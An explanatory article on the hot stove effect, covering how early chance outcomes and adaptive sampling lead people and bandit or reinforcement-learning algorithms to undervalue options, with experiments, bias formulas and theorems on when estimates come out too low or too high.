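# How early chance outcomes fix wrong beliefs in learning agents

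## What is the hot stove effect?

The hot stove effect is the tendency of a learner, human or machine, to undervalue options that gave poor results early on. Suppose a diner tries a good restaurant on a bad night, decides the kitchen is poor and never goes back. Only another meal there could correct this mistake, so it persists. If the restaurant is instead mediocre but happens to cook well that evening, the diner overrates it and returns, and two or three ordinary meals correct the mistake. Denrell and Le Mens (2023) also use restaurants to make this point in *The Hot Stove Effect*. Returning to places one likes is usually sensible, but it leaves underestimates uncorrected more often than overestimates.

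The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

### Where the idea came from

Jerker Denrell and James March introduced the phrase to research in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). March was already known for his work on how organisations divide their effort between trying new things and exploiting what they know. Denrell and March wanted to explain why people and organisations so often look averse to risk and resistant to change. The usual explanation was a trait, such as a manager's dislike of uncertainty or a firm's conservative culture. They argued that a learner with no such trait could end up behaving the same way, simply by repeating what had worked.

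An option with variable results will sometimes begin with a bad one, even if it is good on average. A learner that repeats successes and drops failures will then drop it and never see the better results that would have followed. This does not happen to an option with steady results. Over many learners and many choices, behaviour therefore drifts towards the safe options, even though nobody dislikes risk itself. Learners can drop new methods in the same way if a lack of practice makes the first attempts go badly. The argument also applies to competitive selection, where unsuccessful practices die out and successful ones spread without any individual learning anything.

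Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning makes learners more likely to choose risky and new activities. A diner who forgets the overcooked fish, for example, may well return to the restaurant. Such learning protects against the hot stove effect, but it also keeps learners longer with options that really are bad.

The bias appears even when an agent does not avoid an option completely. For example, an employer may prefer graduates of one university but still hire a few from another when the first does not supply enough. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that estimates stay too low on average even when a poor first impression only reduces the number of later samples.

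### The vocabulary, with two machines

Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Machine A always gives 5 points. Machine B gives 10 or 2 with equal chance, so it is better on average, at 6 points, but the player does not know this. Each machine is an *option* (or arm), the points from each play are the *reward*, and the player's running average of a machine's rewards is its *estimate*. A repeated choice in which the player sees only the reward of the chosen option is called a *bandit problem*, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine.

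A *greedy learner* always takes the option with the highest current estimate. Suppose it tries each machine once. Half the time B pays 2, so the estimate for B falls below 5 and the learner plays A from then on. The other half of the time B pays 10 and the learner continues with B. Its first estimate of B is therefore either 4 points too low (*undervaluation*) or 4 points too high (*overvaluation*). Only overvaluation leads to more plays of B, which tend to bring the estimate down towards 6. A learner that starts with a payout of 10 can still switch to A, because a sequence of 10, 2, 2 averages 4.67. Together, these two cases leave at least five in eight greedy learners on the worse machine.

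*Lock-in* is an error that persists because the learner no longer gathers the data that would correct it. It arises from *adaptive sampling*, which means collecting data by a rule that depends on the results so far. *Regret* is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. A learner stuck on A loses 1 point a round on average, or about 1,000 points after 1,000 rounds. Regret that keeps growing at a constant rate like this is called *linear regret*.

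The remedy is *exploration*, which means choosing an option partly for the information it gives. A player might pick a machine at random once in twenty rounds, or add an *exploration bonus* to the estimate for each machine. The bonus is larger when the estimate is more uncertain, so a machine tried only once gets another chance. The player earns less by exploring when the neglected machine turns out to be as bad as it looked.

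Reinforcement learning extends the bandit problem to an agent, such as a program playing a video game, whose actions also change the situation it faces next. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training raises the probability of actions that led to reward. In *on-policy sampling*, the agent's current policy generates the training data, so an action the agent almost never takes produces almost no data.

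Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the method to language models. People pick which of two responses to the same request they prefer, and developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which predicts how much people like a response. They then train the language model to achieve a high reward model score minus a *KL penalty*, which discourages it from moving away from the *reference policy*, the model as it stood before this training. A smaller penalty strength, written β, lets the model move further. In a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program that checks whether an answer is correct replaces the reward model.

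### Evidence from people

If errors persist because people avoid the options they misjudge, then showing people the results of the options they turned down should remove those errors. Several experiments compare a group that sees only the outcomes of its own choices, as in ordinary life, with a group that sees every outcome.

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning made the comparison in 2010 with a trust game, for which PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* gives the figures. Each of 120 participants received €7.50 and could keep it or give it to a stranger. If they gave it away, the amount grew to €30, and the stranger either shared it equally or kept it all. Participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and decided for each one whether to hand over the money. One group learned how every stranger had behaved, and another learned this only about the strangers they had trusted. *Trust as a personal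 resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes a third group that received no feedback.

Participants thought that 52% of the strangers would share, but 80% did. Those who saw every outcome raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time. Those who saw outcomes only after trusting failed to notice that their suspicion was unfounded, and so did those who saw nothing. Full feedback still left the estimate nine points too low, so the Association for Psychological Science's summary, which describes reduced cynicism, is more accurate than Fetchenhauer and colleagues' claim that the bias vanished.

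The participants already underestimated trustworthiness before the experiment began. The experiment therefore shows that selective feedback preserves an error, but not whether a run of bad luck caused it. This pessimism is widespread. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that participants in each of 51 seminars with senior managers of an international bank underestimated trustworthiness by at least 15%.

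Todd Gureckis and fellow psychologists have studied lock-in using a task that involves no luck. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that stays stable despite long experience. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) repeated the 2018 task with 215 adults online. Participants saw cartoon bees that differed in four features (antennae, body, legs and wings) and chose whether to approach each one for honey. Bees with a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and a striped body, were dangerous. Participants lost 3 points for approaching a dangerous bee, earned 1 for approaching a friendly bee, and kept the same score if they avoided a bee. The learning phase lasted 128 rounds, in eight blocks that each showed all 16 possible bees once.

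Many people settled on a simpler rule that used only one feature, such as avoiding every bee with six legs. Of the 16 bees, 12 are friendly and 4 dangerous, and approaching all of them earns zero points overall. The one-feature rule earns 8 points a block and the correct rule 12. The one-feature rule survives because a person who follows it never suffers a loss and never approaches the four friendly six-legged bees that would show that the rule is wrong. Li and colleagues found that 39.1% of participants in this condition were using the one-feature rule in the final test. Full feedback made the odds of using the correct rule rather than the one-feature rule about three times as high during learning and about four times as high in the test. In the original experiment by Rich and Gureckis, fewer than a quarter of those who saw only the outcomes of their own approaches learned the correct rule,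 while most of those with full feedback did.

Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that approaching bees with the marked combination earned people 3 points and approaching any other bee lost them 1 point. People who saw only the outcomes of their own approaches now did much better, with odds of using the correct rule in the test about eight times as high as under the original payoffs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra attention that losses attract. The asymmetry in error correction predicts the same result even if losses attract no extra attention. Under the reversed payoffs, a one-feature rule overvalues four bad bees in every block, so people approach them, and each approach brings a loss that contradicts the rule.

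The effect also occurs in crowds rating products online, where no individual needs to learn anything. A product's average rating serves as the estimate, and each new customer's rating is a new sample. Customers pass over badly rated products, so an undeservedly low average receives few new ratings and stays low. Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2018), in *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd*, analysed more than 80 million ratings and found that highly rated items attract more further ratings than poorly rated ones. In their simulations, this pattern pushed averages below true quality, most strongly for items with few ratings, which then ranked lower than they deserved. An experiment and the rating data both fitted this prediction. Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) later extended the work to more than 160 million ratings from Amazon, Yelp, Goodreads and the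 cannabis site Weedmaps. Rating counts can show directly that good averages draw more raters, but the true quality of a book or a restaurant is much harder to observe, so the evidence that averages are too low depends more on the simulations and the experiment.

Even with full feedback, people do not always return to a good option. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared people facing an option that improved over time with people facing one that got worse. When participants saw only the results of their own choices, they picked the better option 44% of the time after an improvement and 67% after a decline, a gap of 23 points. When they saw all results, the gap narrowed to 12 points (52% against 64%). Avoidance may account for a good part of the difference, but people were slow to notice improvement even when they saw all results.

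### The rival explanation: small samples

People may also misjudge a risky option because they consult only a few of the results they have seen. Greg Barron and Ido Erev proposed this *reliance on small samples* to explain how people choose between unmarked buttons on a screen. The few results people remember usually don't include a rare one, so they act as if it hardly ever happened. Unlike people subject to the hot stove effect, who never collected the data they lack, these people have the data but neglect most of it.

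Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tried to compare the importance of the two. He paid 42 students in Kyoto to work through three problems, each of which Barron and Erev had earlier given to 48 people. In each problem the students pressed one of two buttons 400 times and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed.

| Problem | Better button (average) | Other button (average) | Better button chosen, Barron and Erev | Better button chosen, Fujikawa |
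|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points with probability 0.8 (3.2) | 3 points for certain (3) | 63% | 48% |
| 2 | 4 points with probability 0.2 (0.8) | 3 points with probability 0.25 (0.75) | 51% | 55% |
| 3 | 32 points with probability 0.1 (3.2) | 3 points for certain (3) | 28% | 22% |

Problem 1 can separate the two explanations because they favour opposite choices there, whereas in Problem 3 both favour the certain 3 points. In Problem 1, someone who recalls three past results from the better button will find no zero among them about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and the button then looks like a sure 4 points against 3. Reliance on small samples therefore favours the better button, while the hot stove effect leads people to avoid it after a zero. Barron and Erev's 63% suggested that small samples mattered more. Fujikawa read his own 48% as a sign that the two effects roughly cancel,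 and concluded that the hot stove effect is as important as reliance on small samples.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The 15-point difference is between two experiments with different participants, and Fujikawa had no group that saw the payoffs of both buttons. Also, in Problem 1, two of the 42 students never pressed the better button in 400 rounds, three pressed it once and one pressed it twice. A bad payoff from that button cannot have put off the two who never pressed it. Leaving those two out would barely change the average (it would be about 50%), but their results show that a low rate of choice is not enough to identify the hot stove effect. The evidence is firmer that both tendencies exist and that which one appears depends on feedback. As Fujikawa notes, most of the clearest evidence for neglect of rare events comes from experiments that reveal the payoff of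 the button not chosen, or that let or make people sample freely, and these designs prevent the hot stove effect.

### Three causes of a lasting error

To an observer, the two students who never pressed the better button looked just like someone who had tried it and been unlucky. It is similarly hard to tell why a machine learner keeps avoiding a good option. There are at least three possible reasons, and each requires a different fix.

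Denrell and March described how unlucky early samples cause the hot stove effect. The learner tried machine B, drew a 2 and stopped playing it. The low draw was due to chance, so if the same learner is run several more times with fresh draws, some of the copies will settle on B. Taking more samples before settling, or occasionally retrying a rejected machine, reduces the error.

A starting policy that hardly ever tries an option can produce the same behaviour without any misleading evidence. Suppose an agent begins with a probability of 1 in 10,000 of playing B and trains for 1,000 rounds. In about nine runs out of ten it will never play B, and fresh draws will not help in those runs because B was never drawn. The trust-game participants were closer to this case than to the unlucky diner, since they were reluctant before they received any feedback. For language models, the relevant quantity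 is *coverage*, the probability that the sampling policy gives to the responses that matter. If coverage is poor, either the starting policy has to change or the data must come from somewhere else.

Overfitting is a fault in how the learner uses data. A neural network that trains many times on a small early batch can fit the chance patterns in that batch so closely that later data change it too little, even if there is plenty of corrective evidence. Full feedback would correct both the unlucky learner and the one that never tried B, but it can fail to correct an overfitted network. The bee task also involves a bad generalisation from early experience, but it differs from overfitting because the one-feature rule was too simple for the data, not too closely fitted to it. Full feedback also helped most people in that task find the right rule.

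The causes can also occur together. A network that overfits an unlucky first batch will assign the option a low value and stop choosing it. The mistake then persists because the network gets little new data about the option and learns little from the data it does get.

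## Why do learners end up undervaluing options?

Learners undervalue options because they sample an option less after a bad start than after a good one. Denrell calculates the size of the resulting error in a two-period model. The learner averages its rewards correctly, so any error comes from luck and the rule for collecting samples.

### A model with two periods

In the first period, the learner samples an option k times and averages the rewards. In the second, it takes h more samples if that average was above a threshold c, and a smaller number, l, if not. The final estimate is the average of all the rewards from both periods.

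In Denrell's main example, rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the correct estimate is 0. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative.

Suppose an option's true value is 0, but the learner's first two samples average +1. The learner then takes ten more samples. Each has an expected value of 0, so the expected total remains 2 and the expected final estimate is 2/12, or 1/6. If the first two samples average −1 instead, the learner takes only one more, and the expected final estimate is −2/3. Both initial estimates are off by 1, but the expected error that remains is four times as large after the unlucky start.

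Good and bad starts are equally likely here, but the remaining errors do not cancel. The half of learners who start above zero average 0.56 at first and 0.09 at the end. The other half average −0.56 at first and −0.38 at the end. The final mean across both halves is −0.141, which is the bias Denrell reports.

Denrell also reports that 58.7% of learners finish with an estimate below the true value (an exact calculation gives 58.5%). About 37% of learners with a lucky start end below zero, while only about 20% of those with an unlucky start end above it.

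The rewards are unbiased. The lucky learners take 12 samples and finish with estimates 0.094 too high, a total surplus of 1.13 points each. The unlucky ones take 3 samples and finish 0.376 too low, a total deficit of 1.13 points each. These cancel, so pooling all the samples from all the learners would give an average of exactly 0. The average belief is still too low because each learner's belief counts equally, whether it rests on 3 samples or 12.

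### What makes the bias larger

For normally distributed rewards with true mean 0 and standard deviation σ, Denrell derives a general formula:

bias = −[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × exp(−c²k / 2σ²)

The bias grows with the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, because more variable rewards produce more extreme first averages. Raising σ from 1 to 5 in the main example makes the bias five times as large, at −0.705. The share of learners who finish below zero stays the same, since multiplying every reward by five doesn't change any signs.

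The bias also grows with the gap between h and l. The table shows the formula's results for different values of l, with k fixed at 2 and h at 10.

| Further samples after a bad start (l) | Bias |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.235 |
| 1 | −0.141 |
| 2 | −0.094 |
| 5 | −0.034 |
| 10 | 0 |

The first row is the classic hot stove effect, in which the learner avoids the option completely. A single extra sample removes 40% of the bias. Changing h has less effect. With unlimited samples after a good start, the bias would grow only from −0.141 to −0.188, because lucky learners already lose most of their error with ten samples. The bias therefore depends more on how much a learner samples after a disappointment than after a success.

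A longer first period helps too. With 20 initial samples instead of two, the bias falls to −0.025.

The last factor in the formula depends on the threshold. The bias is largest when the threshold equals the option's true mean, because chance then determines which learners continue. If the threshold is 1 point above the true mean, about 92% of learners fall below it and take the same small sample, and the bias shrinks to −0.052. The threshold is often the value of a rival option, so options about as good as their rivals are the most prone to this bias.

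Learners undervalue options on average even when rewards are not normally distributed. If a learner takes k samples in the first period and n more afterward, the expected final error is the first-period error multiplied by k/(k + n). This multiplier is smaller after a good start, because n is larger. First-period errors average zero, so shrinking the positive ones more than the negative ones makes the average final error negative. Denrell's Theorem 1 states the result for any reward distribution with a finite mean: if the learner takes more second-period samples when the first average is higher, the expected final estimate is below the true mean. If the learner instead samples more after bad results, the expected estimate is too high. For example, an employer who retests only the applicants who fail the first test, and then averages each applicant's scores, will overrate applicants on average.

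Theorem 1 is about the average estimate across learners, so it does not guarantee that most learners' estimates are too low. The 2024 version of the paper adds that guarantee for symmetric, single-peaked distributions.

Many learners, both people and programs, give more weight to recent rewards than to old ones. One common rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction b of the way towards each new reward:

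new estimate = (1 − b) × old estimate + b × reward

After n further samples, an average of (1 − b)ⁿ of the earlier error remains. With b = 0.2, 11% remains after ten samples and 80% after one, so the asymmetry persists. Denrell's Theorem 3 proves that these learners also undervalue the option on average. The theorem assumes that the learner's starting estimate is exactly right, which separates the effect of bad luck from that of initial scepticism.

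### The same bias in bandit algorithms

In a bandit problem, a learner compares several options, and its estimates of them all change as it learns. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the bias still occurs in this setting. Their theorem covers any selection rule that meets two conditions.

The first condition, *Exploit*, applies to two histories that are identical except that one option has a higher average in one of them, from the same number of samples. If the learner would choose that option in the history with the lower average, it must also choose it in the one with the higher average. The condition still allows exploration, because the learner may favour an option it has rarely tried.

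The second condition is *independence of irrelevant options*. When the learner does not choose option A, the results from A must not affect which of the other options it chooses. Otherwise, a good result from A could change the order in which the learner tries B and C, and the results from those options could then keep it from choosing A. This cannot happen with only two options, so Exploit alone is enough in that case.

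Under these conditions, the expected average of every option is at or below its true mean after any fixed number of rounds. The bias is zero only if the number of times the learner samples an option does not depend on that option's results. Nie and colleagues show that the theorem applies to several standard algorithms:

- the greedy learner;
- ε-greedy, which makes the greedy choice most of the time but picks an option at random with a small probability ε;
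- lil' UCB, which adds an exploration bonus to each estimate;
- Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option from the learner's current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw.

The proof first fixes the results of all the other options and the algorithm's random choices, so that only the sequence of rewards from option A can vary. As in the two-period model, an average that is too high by chance falls back towards A's true value, while one that is too low tends to stay low.

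To turn this into a proof, Nie and colleagues ask which rule satisfying Exploit would give A the highest expected average. Suppose that under this rule a lucky sequence leads to more samples of A than an unlucky one. Then either the unlucky average is below the truth, and more samples would raise it, or the lucky average is above the truth, and fewer samples would keep it higher. Either change brings the two sample sizes closer together and raises the expected average, so the rule was not the best. The best rule must therefore sample A equally often whatever its rewards. That rule has zero bias, so no rule that satisfies Exploit can have a positive bias.

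A small case shows where the loss comes from. Two options each pay 1 or 0, with success probabilities μ₁ and μ₂. A greedy learner tries each once and gives the third round to the better result, or to option 1 if they tie. Nie and colleagues calculate the biases after three rounds:

bias of option 1 = −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

bias of option 2 = −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

If both probabilities are 0.5, each bias is −0.0625. The learner skips option 1 in the third round only when option 1 has failed and option 2 has succeeded, which happens a quarter of the time. Option 1's estimate then stays at 0, whereas another try would have raised it to 0.25 on average. Missing that increase a quarter of the time lowers its average estimate by 0.0625.

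Learners can undervalue the better option more than the worse one. When option 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and option 2 with probability 0.8, the biases are −0.036 for option 1 and −0.008 for option 2.

Nie and colleagues also measured the bias in simulations, averaging over 1,000 runs. Rewards had a standard deviation of 1. The two-option problems had true means of 1 and 0.75, and the five-option problems had means between 0.25 and 1.

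| Problem | Greedy | ε-greedy (ε = 0.1) | lil' UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options, 8 rounds | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| 2 options, 16 rounds | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| 5 options, 20 rounds | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| 5 options, 40 rounds | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.35 |

In the two-option case, these errors are at least as large as the 0.25 difference the learner is trying to detect. Exploration does little to reduce errors over so few rounds, although ε-greedy is already improving in the last row.

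Learners often undervalue several options at once. After 100 rounds of another simulation with the same two options, greedy learners undervalued both in 39% of runs and neither in 11%. If they had fixed the number of samples in advance, each figure would have been 25%.

The size of the bias also depends on how far apart the options' true means are. When Nie and colleagues ran lil' UCB on three options and moved their true means further apart, the bias of the worst option first grew and then shrank. They suggest that an option's bias is largest when one bad result can change how often the learner returns to it. If the option is far behind, the learner would rarely choose it anyway. This fits the threshold term in Denrell's formula. They also suggest that the bias is smaller when two options are very close, which the formula does not predict. The formula assumes that one comparison determines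 how many samples follow, whereas lil' UCB keeps comparing, so it soon samples an option again if that option is only slightly behind.

A short identity ties these results together. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed that

bias = −Cov(estimate, number of samples) / expected number of samples

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. The identity follows from the balance of surplus and deficit in the two-period model. Across many runs, the total reward from an option equals its true mean times the number of samples, on average. The total reward is also the estimate times the number of samples. If high estimates go with large samples, the average of that product is greater than the product of the two averages, so the average estimate must be below the true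 mean. In Denrell's example the covariance is 1.06 and learners take 7.5 samples on average, which again gives a bias of −0.141.

Shin and colleagues also replaced the two conditions with a weaker requirement that improving any single result from an option never reduces the number of times the learner samples it. Their conclusion and that of Nie and colleagues apply when the option and the number of rounds are chosen in advance. Stopping an experiment because the results look good, or reporting only the winning option, pushes estimates upward.

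### Would a rational learner allow for this?

The bias can remain even when learners take account of how much evidence they have, trusting three samples less than twelve. *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) proves that systematic errors can persist even when people process their information perfectly and know how they came to have it, if they care about the rewards while they search instead of sampling purely to learn.

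Denrell examines the question for a Bayesian learner, who starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for how good the option might be. The learner then updates the prior by the rules of probability. Averaged over all learners, the final belief equals the prior mean, so there is no bias on average (Theorem 4). But most learners finish below the prior mean if they sample more after good results (Theorem 5).

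A small example shows both parts. Suppose half of all options are good and succeed three times in four, while the other half are poor and succeed one time in four. Learners know this, so before trying an option they expect a success rate of 50%. Each learner tries one option once, then stops if it fails or tries it twice more if it succeeds. The expected outcomes for 32 learners are as follows.

| First try | Later tries | Learners | Final belief about the success rate |
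|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | None | 16 | 37.5% |
| Success | Two failures | 3 | 37.5% |
| Success | One of each | 6 | 62.5% |
| Success | Two successes | 7 | 73.2% |

Nineteen of the 32 learners finish with a belief below 50%, but the average belief is still exactly 50% because the pessimists are, on average, less extreme than the optimists. The pessimists are 12.5 points below the prior mean, while seven of the 13 optimists are 23.2 points above it. Most of the pessimists have seen just one result, which is too little evidence for a strong belief, while the optimists have seen three.

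The average must stay at 50% under any sampling rule, because a Bayesian learner that expected the next results to lower its belief on average should already have lowered it. Denrell's proof of Theorem 4 uses this property, which holds for any distribution of rewards. A Bayesian learner adjusts each sample average towards the prior mean, and adjusts it more strongly when the sample is small. If true means and individual rewards both vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the prior mean is 0, the learner multiplies an average of 3 samples by 0.75 and an average of 12 samples by 0.92.

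Theorem 5 requires normally distributed rewards and a normal prior. Denrell simulated the earlier sampling rule (two samples, then ten or one) with these standard deviations and found that 53.4% of Bayesian learners finished below the prior mean, rising to 57.7% with noisier rewards. The paper gives the variance of the noisier rewards as 5, but 57.7% is the correct figure for a standard deviation of 5. A variance of 5 would give 55.9%.

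The theorem compares beliefs with the prior mean, not with the true value of each learner's own option, so Denrell's description of the result as most learners underestimating what they are learning about is too strong. In the table's example, everyone with a good option believes its success rate is below 75%, and everyone with a poor option believes its rate is above 25%, so exactly half underestimate their own option. The same is true in the normal case, where the true value is equally likely to lie above or below the learner's belief, whatever the evidence.

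The objection is therefore partly right. A Bayesian learner with a correct prior is not biased on average, and its beliefs are as accurate as its evidence allows. But in a group of such learners, more will underestimate an option than overestimate it. Denrell points out that a firm can therefore underrate some universities' graduates without being prejudiced or reasoning poorly.

### When the bias disappears

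The bias in a plain average disappears if the learner keeps sampling the option. In the two-period model, suppose the learner takes 1,000 more samples after a good start and 100 after a bad one. It still samples the option more after good results, but the bias is only −0.005 because 100 samples outweigh two unlucky ones.

*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that an option's sample average converges to its true mean if the number of samples grows without limit in practically every run, however strongly earlier results influence the choices. It is not enough for the average number of samples across runs to keep growing.

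They illustrate the difference with a learner that tries an option once, abandons it forever if the result is extreme, and otherwise never leaves it. Suppose the true mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and "extreme" means more than 1.96 away from 0. In 95% of runs the learner keeps sampling the option forever, so the average number of samples grows without limit. In the other 5%, its estimate stays wrong by more than 1.96.

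The simulations by Nie and colleagues show the same contrast between algorithms. After 1,000 rounds, the greedy learner's bias was still −0.20 with two options and −0.21 with five, because it never returned to some options after the first few rounds. The bias of ε-greedy was essentially zero over long runs, because it never stops trying every option. With lil' UCB, the bias of the best option faded quickly, but the weaker options could remain undervalued for hundreds of rounds because the algorithm samples them less and less often. So a negative bias at one moment is not evidence of lock-in, because the learner may still be collecting the data that will remove it.

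Most of this work establishes the direction of the bias but gives less information about its size. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) gives precise approximations for widely used algorithms if they are stable, which here means that the number of samples of each option settles close to a predictable value. A greedy learner is not stable, since it may sample the same option three times in one run and almost every round in another. Analysts who know the sampling rule can correct the estimates afterwards, but this does not help a learner that has already acted on the wrong ones.

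Some learners keep undervaluing an option even if they never stop sampling it. A plain average gives each new reward less weight than the last, so it eventually settles. An estimate that always moves a fixed fraction b of the way towards the latest reward never settles, and its low errors last longer because the learner samples the option less often when the estimate is low. Suppose machine B pays 10 or 2 with equal chance, and a learner remembers only its last payout (b = 1). It plays B every round while it remembers a 10, but only one round in five, on average, while it remembers a 2. Each remembered 10 therefore lasts one round, while each remembered 2 lasts five on average. The learner's estimate averages 3.3 over time, far below the true mean of 6, and this gap remains however long the learner plays. A smaller b reduces the permanent undervaluation because a single bad payout moves the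 estimate less.

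## When do learners overvalue options instead?

An estimate tends to come out too high when data collection stops because results are good, or when someone compares several options and reports the best-looking one. The downward bias described above applies to an option chosen in advance and judged after a fixed number of rounds. Shin and colleagues show that dropping either condition can reverse the bias.

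### Stopping early and reporting the winner

A fair coin illustrates the three effects. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, so the true mean is 0.5.

| What the results decide | Rule | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option to sample | Flip once. After heads, flip again. After tails, spend the second round on another option. | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| When to stop | Flip once. After heads, stop. After tails, flip once more. | 0.625 | +0.125 |
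| Which option to report | Flip two coins once each and report the higher score. | 0.75 | +0.25 |

High averages come with more flips under the sampling rule but fewer under the stopping rule. The covariance between the estimate and the number of samples therefore changes sign, and so does the bias. Shin and colleagues prove that their covariance identity still holds when the results determine the stopping time. If a learner flips a fair coin until the first heads, however long that takes, its estimate of the probability of heads averages 0.69.

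When these rules operate together, learners can end up overvaluing or undervaluing options. In the three-round example, where two options each succeed half the time, the greedy learner's final estimate of each option is 0.0625 too low on average. But if the learner reports only the higher of the two estimates, that figure averages 0.6875, which is 0.1875 too high.

With a different pair of options, the learner undervalues the option it reports instead. Suppose A pays 10 or 6 with equal chance and B always pays 5, but the learner expects 7 from B until it has tried it. The learner has two rounds and starts with A. After a 10 it plays A again, and after a 6 it tries B. It always reports A as the better option, because even 6 beats 5, so choosing the option with the higher estimate adds no upward bias. Its estimate of A averages 7.5, against a true mean of 8.

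Shin and colleagues give a general test for whether reported estimates are too high or too low on average. For each option, take 1 divided by its number of samples if the analyst reports that option, and 0 otherwise. If increasing a single result from the option can never lower this number, the reported estimates are not too low on average. If it can never raise the number, they are not too high on average. If it can raise the number in some cases and lower it in others, the test does not determine the direction of the bias.

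The test shows that lil' UCB overvalues the option it picks when analysts use it to find the best one. The algorithm stops once one option has taken a set multiple of the samples from all the others combined, and then reports that option. Shin and colleagues prove that the option's reported average is always biased upward. In their simulations with three options, the bias was larger when the true means were further apart, because the algorithm stopped sooner, with fewer samples.

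In another simulation, a test alternates between two options and stops as soon as the first looks clearly better. This stopping rule overvalues the first option and undervalues the second, so it exaggerates the difference between them.

Based on these results, they call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper, *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, "misleading for practitioners". An analyst usually wants to know about the options an algorithm ended up favouring. If the analyst assumes that the averages for these options are underestimates, the chosen option may earn less in use than expected. The criticism is only about how broadly the claim applies. The theorem still holds for a learner's belief about a particular option after a set number of rounds, which is the case that matters for the hot stove effect.

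Shin and colleagues' second paper adds another source of bias, which they call *rewinding*. It means going back through the data and reporting an estimate from an earlier moment. Someone who flips a fair coin twice and reports the higher of the two running averages will report 0.625 on average, the same as someone who stops at the first heads or after two flips.

### Why overvaluation usually corrects itself

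The learners Denrell describes correct an overestimate by choosing the option again, but an analyst who publishes an inflated estimate and collects no more data can't correct it this way.

The second paper by Shin and colleagues includes an example of what continued sampling does and doesn't correct. A learner tries two identical options once each and then commits to one of them for good. The average for the option it keeps converges to the true mean, but its estimate of the other still rests on a single sample and may be wrong. Either option could be the one dropped, so neither is certain to end up with an accurate estimate.

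This correction fails if the new results do not reveal the mistake, for example because the harm arrives late or falls on someone else. Suppose a builder saves €5,000 a house by fitting cheap pipes, which cause a later owner €8,000 of damage after fifteen years. The builder's estimate converges on the saving, and each new house makes the builder more confident. Building more houses can't correct the estimate because the damage never enters the builder's records.

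A learner can also overvalue an option only relative to a better one it has dropped. The player who settled on machine A correctly believes that A gives 5 points, but wrongly ranks A above B because their estimate of B is too low. The player can't discover this mistake by playing A more.

### Rare losses and risk taking

Overvaluation can also last when an option's flaw is rare. If an option causes a serious loss once in 100 tries on average, about half of learners will have seen no loss after 69 tries. If the loss occurs once in 1,000 tries, about half will have seen none after 693. Until a learner sees a loss, every result makes the option look better than it is. Statisticians call such rewards *negatively skewed*, meaning that most are a little above the average and a few are far below it.

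Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) develops a formal theory of how this affects risk taking, following earlier simulations by March. In the theory, a risk-neutral learner, which cares only about average reward, can come to prefer a sure payment to a symmetric gamble with the same average, even if it follows the best possible learning policy. Testing a bad gamble lowers the learner's reward, so at some point it is sensible to give up. An unlucky start can bring a learner to that point even with a good gamble. If the gamble is negatively skewed, however, the learner can come to prefer it to the sure payment.

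A simple learner shows both results. It chooses between a sure 5 points and a gamble that also averages 5. It remembers only the gamble's last payout. It takes whichever option looks better in four rounds out of five, and the other option in the remaining round.

| Gamble | Share of rounds on the gamble, seeing only its own payoffs | Share of rounds on the gamble, seeing all payoffs |
|---|---|---|
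| 10 or 0, with equal chance | 32% | 50% |
| 6 with probability 0.9, −4 with probability 0.1 | 62% | 74% |
| 4 with probability 0.9, 14 with probability 0.1 | 22% | 26% |

In the second gamble, a learner that sees only its own payoffs remembers a 6 for 1.25 rounds on average, because it soon plays again and replaces it. It remembers a −4 for an average of five rounds. Ten typical plays produce nine 6s and one −4, which together last 16.25 rounds, so the learner plays in about 62% of rounds. Bad payoffs still last longer than good ones, as in the hot stove effect, but they are too rare to outweigh the good ones.

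This is consistent with Denrell's proof that estimates are too low on average, because a few very low estimates can pull the average down even when the learner overvalues the gamble most of the time. The learner's estimate of the second gamble averages only 2.9 over time, well below the true value of 5, but it is 6 in 69% of rounds. The learner's choices depend on which option looks better in each round.

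The size of the rare loss doesn't affect how often this learner gambles. If the loss is 14 points instead of 4, the gamble's average falls to 4 points, but the learner still takes it in 62% of rounds, which lowers its average score by 0.62 points per round.

In every row, learners choose the gamble in a larger share of rounds when they see all payoffs. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* also predicts that information about the payoffs of rejected options increases risk taking. For the symmetric gamble, this information removes the unjustified preference for the sure payment. For the negatively skewed gamble, it strengthens the learner's preference for gambling, because most of the payoffs the learner sees are good. Full feedback therefore protects against avoiding a good option too soon, but not against trusting an option with rare bad payoffs if the learner relies on the most recent results.

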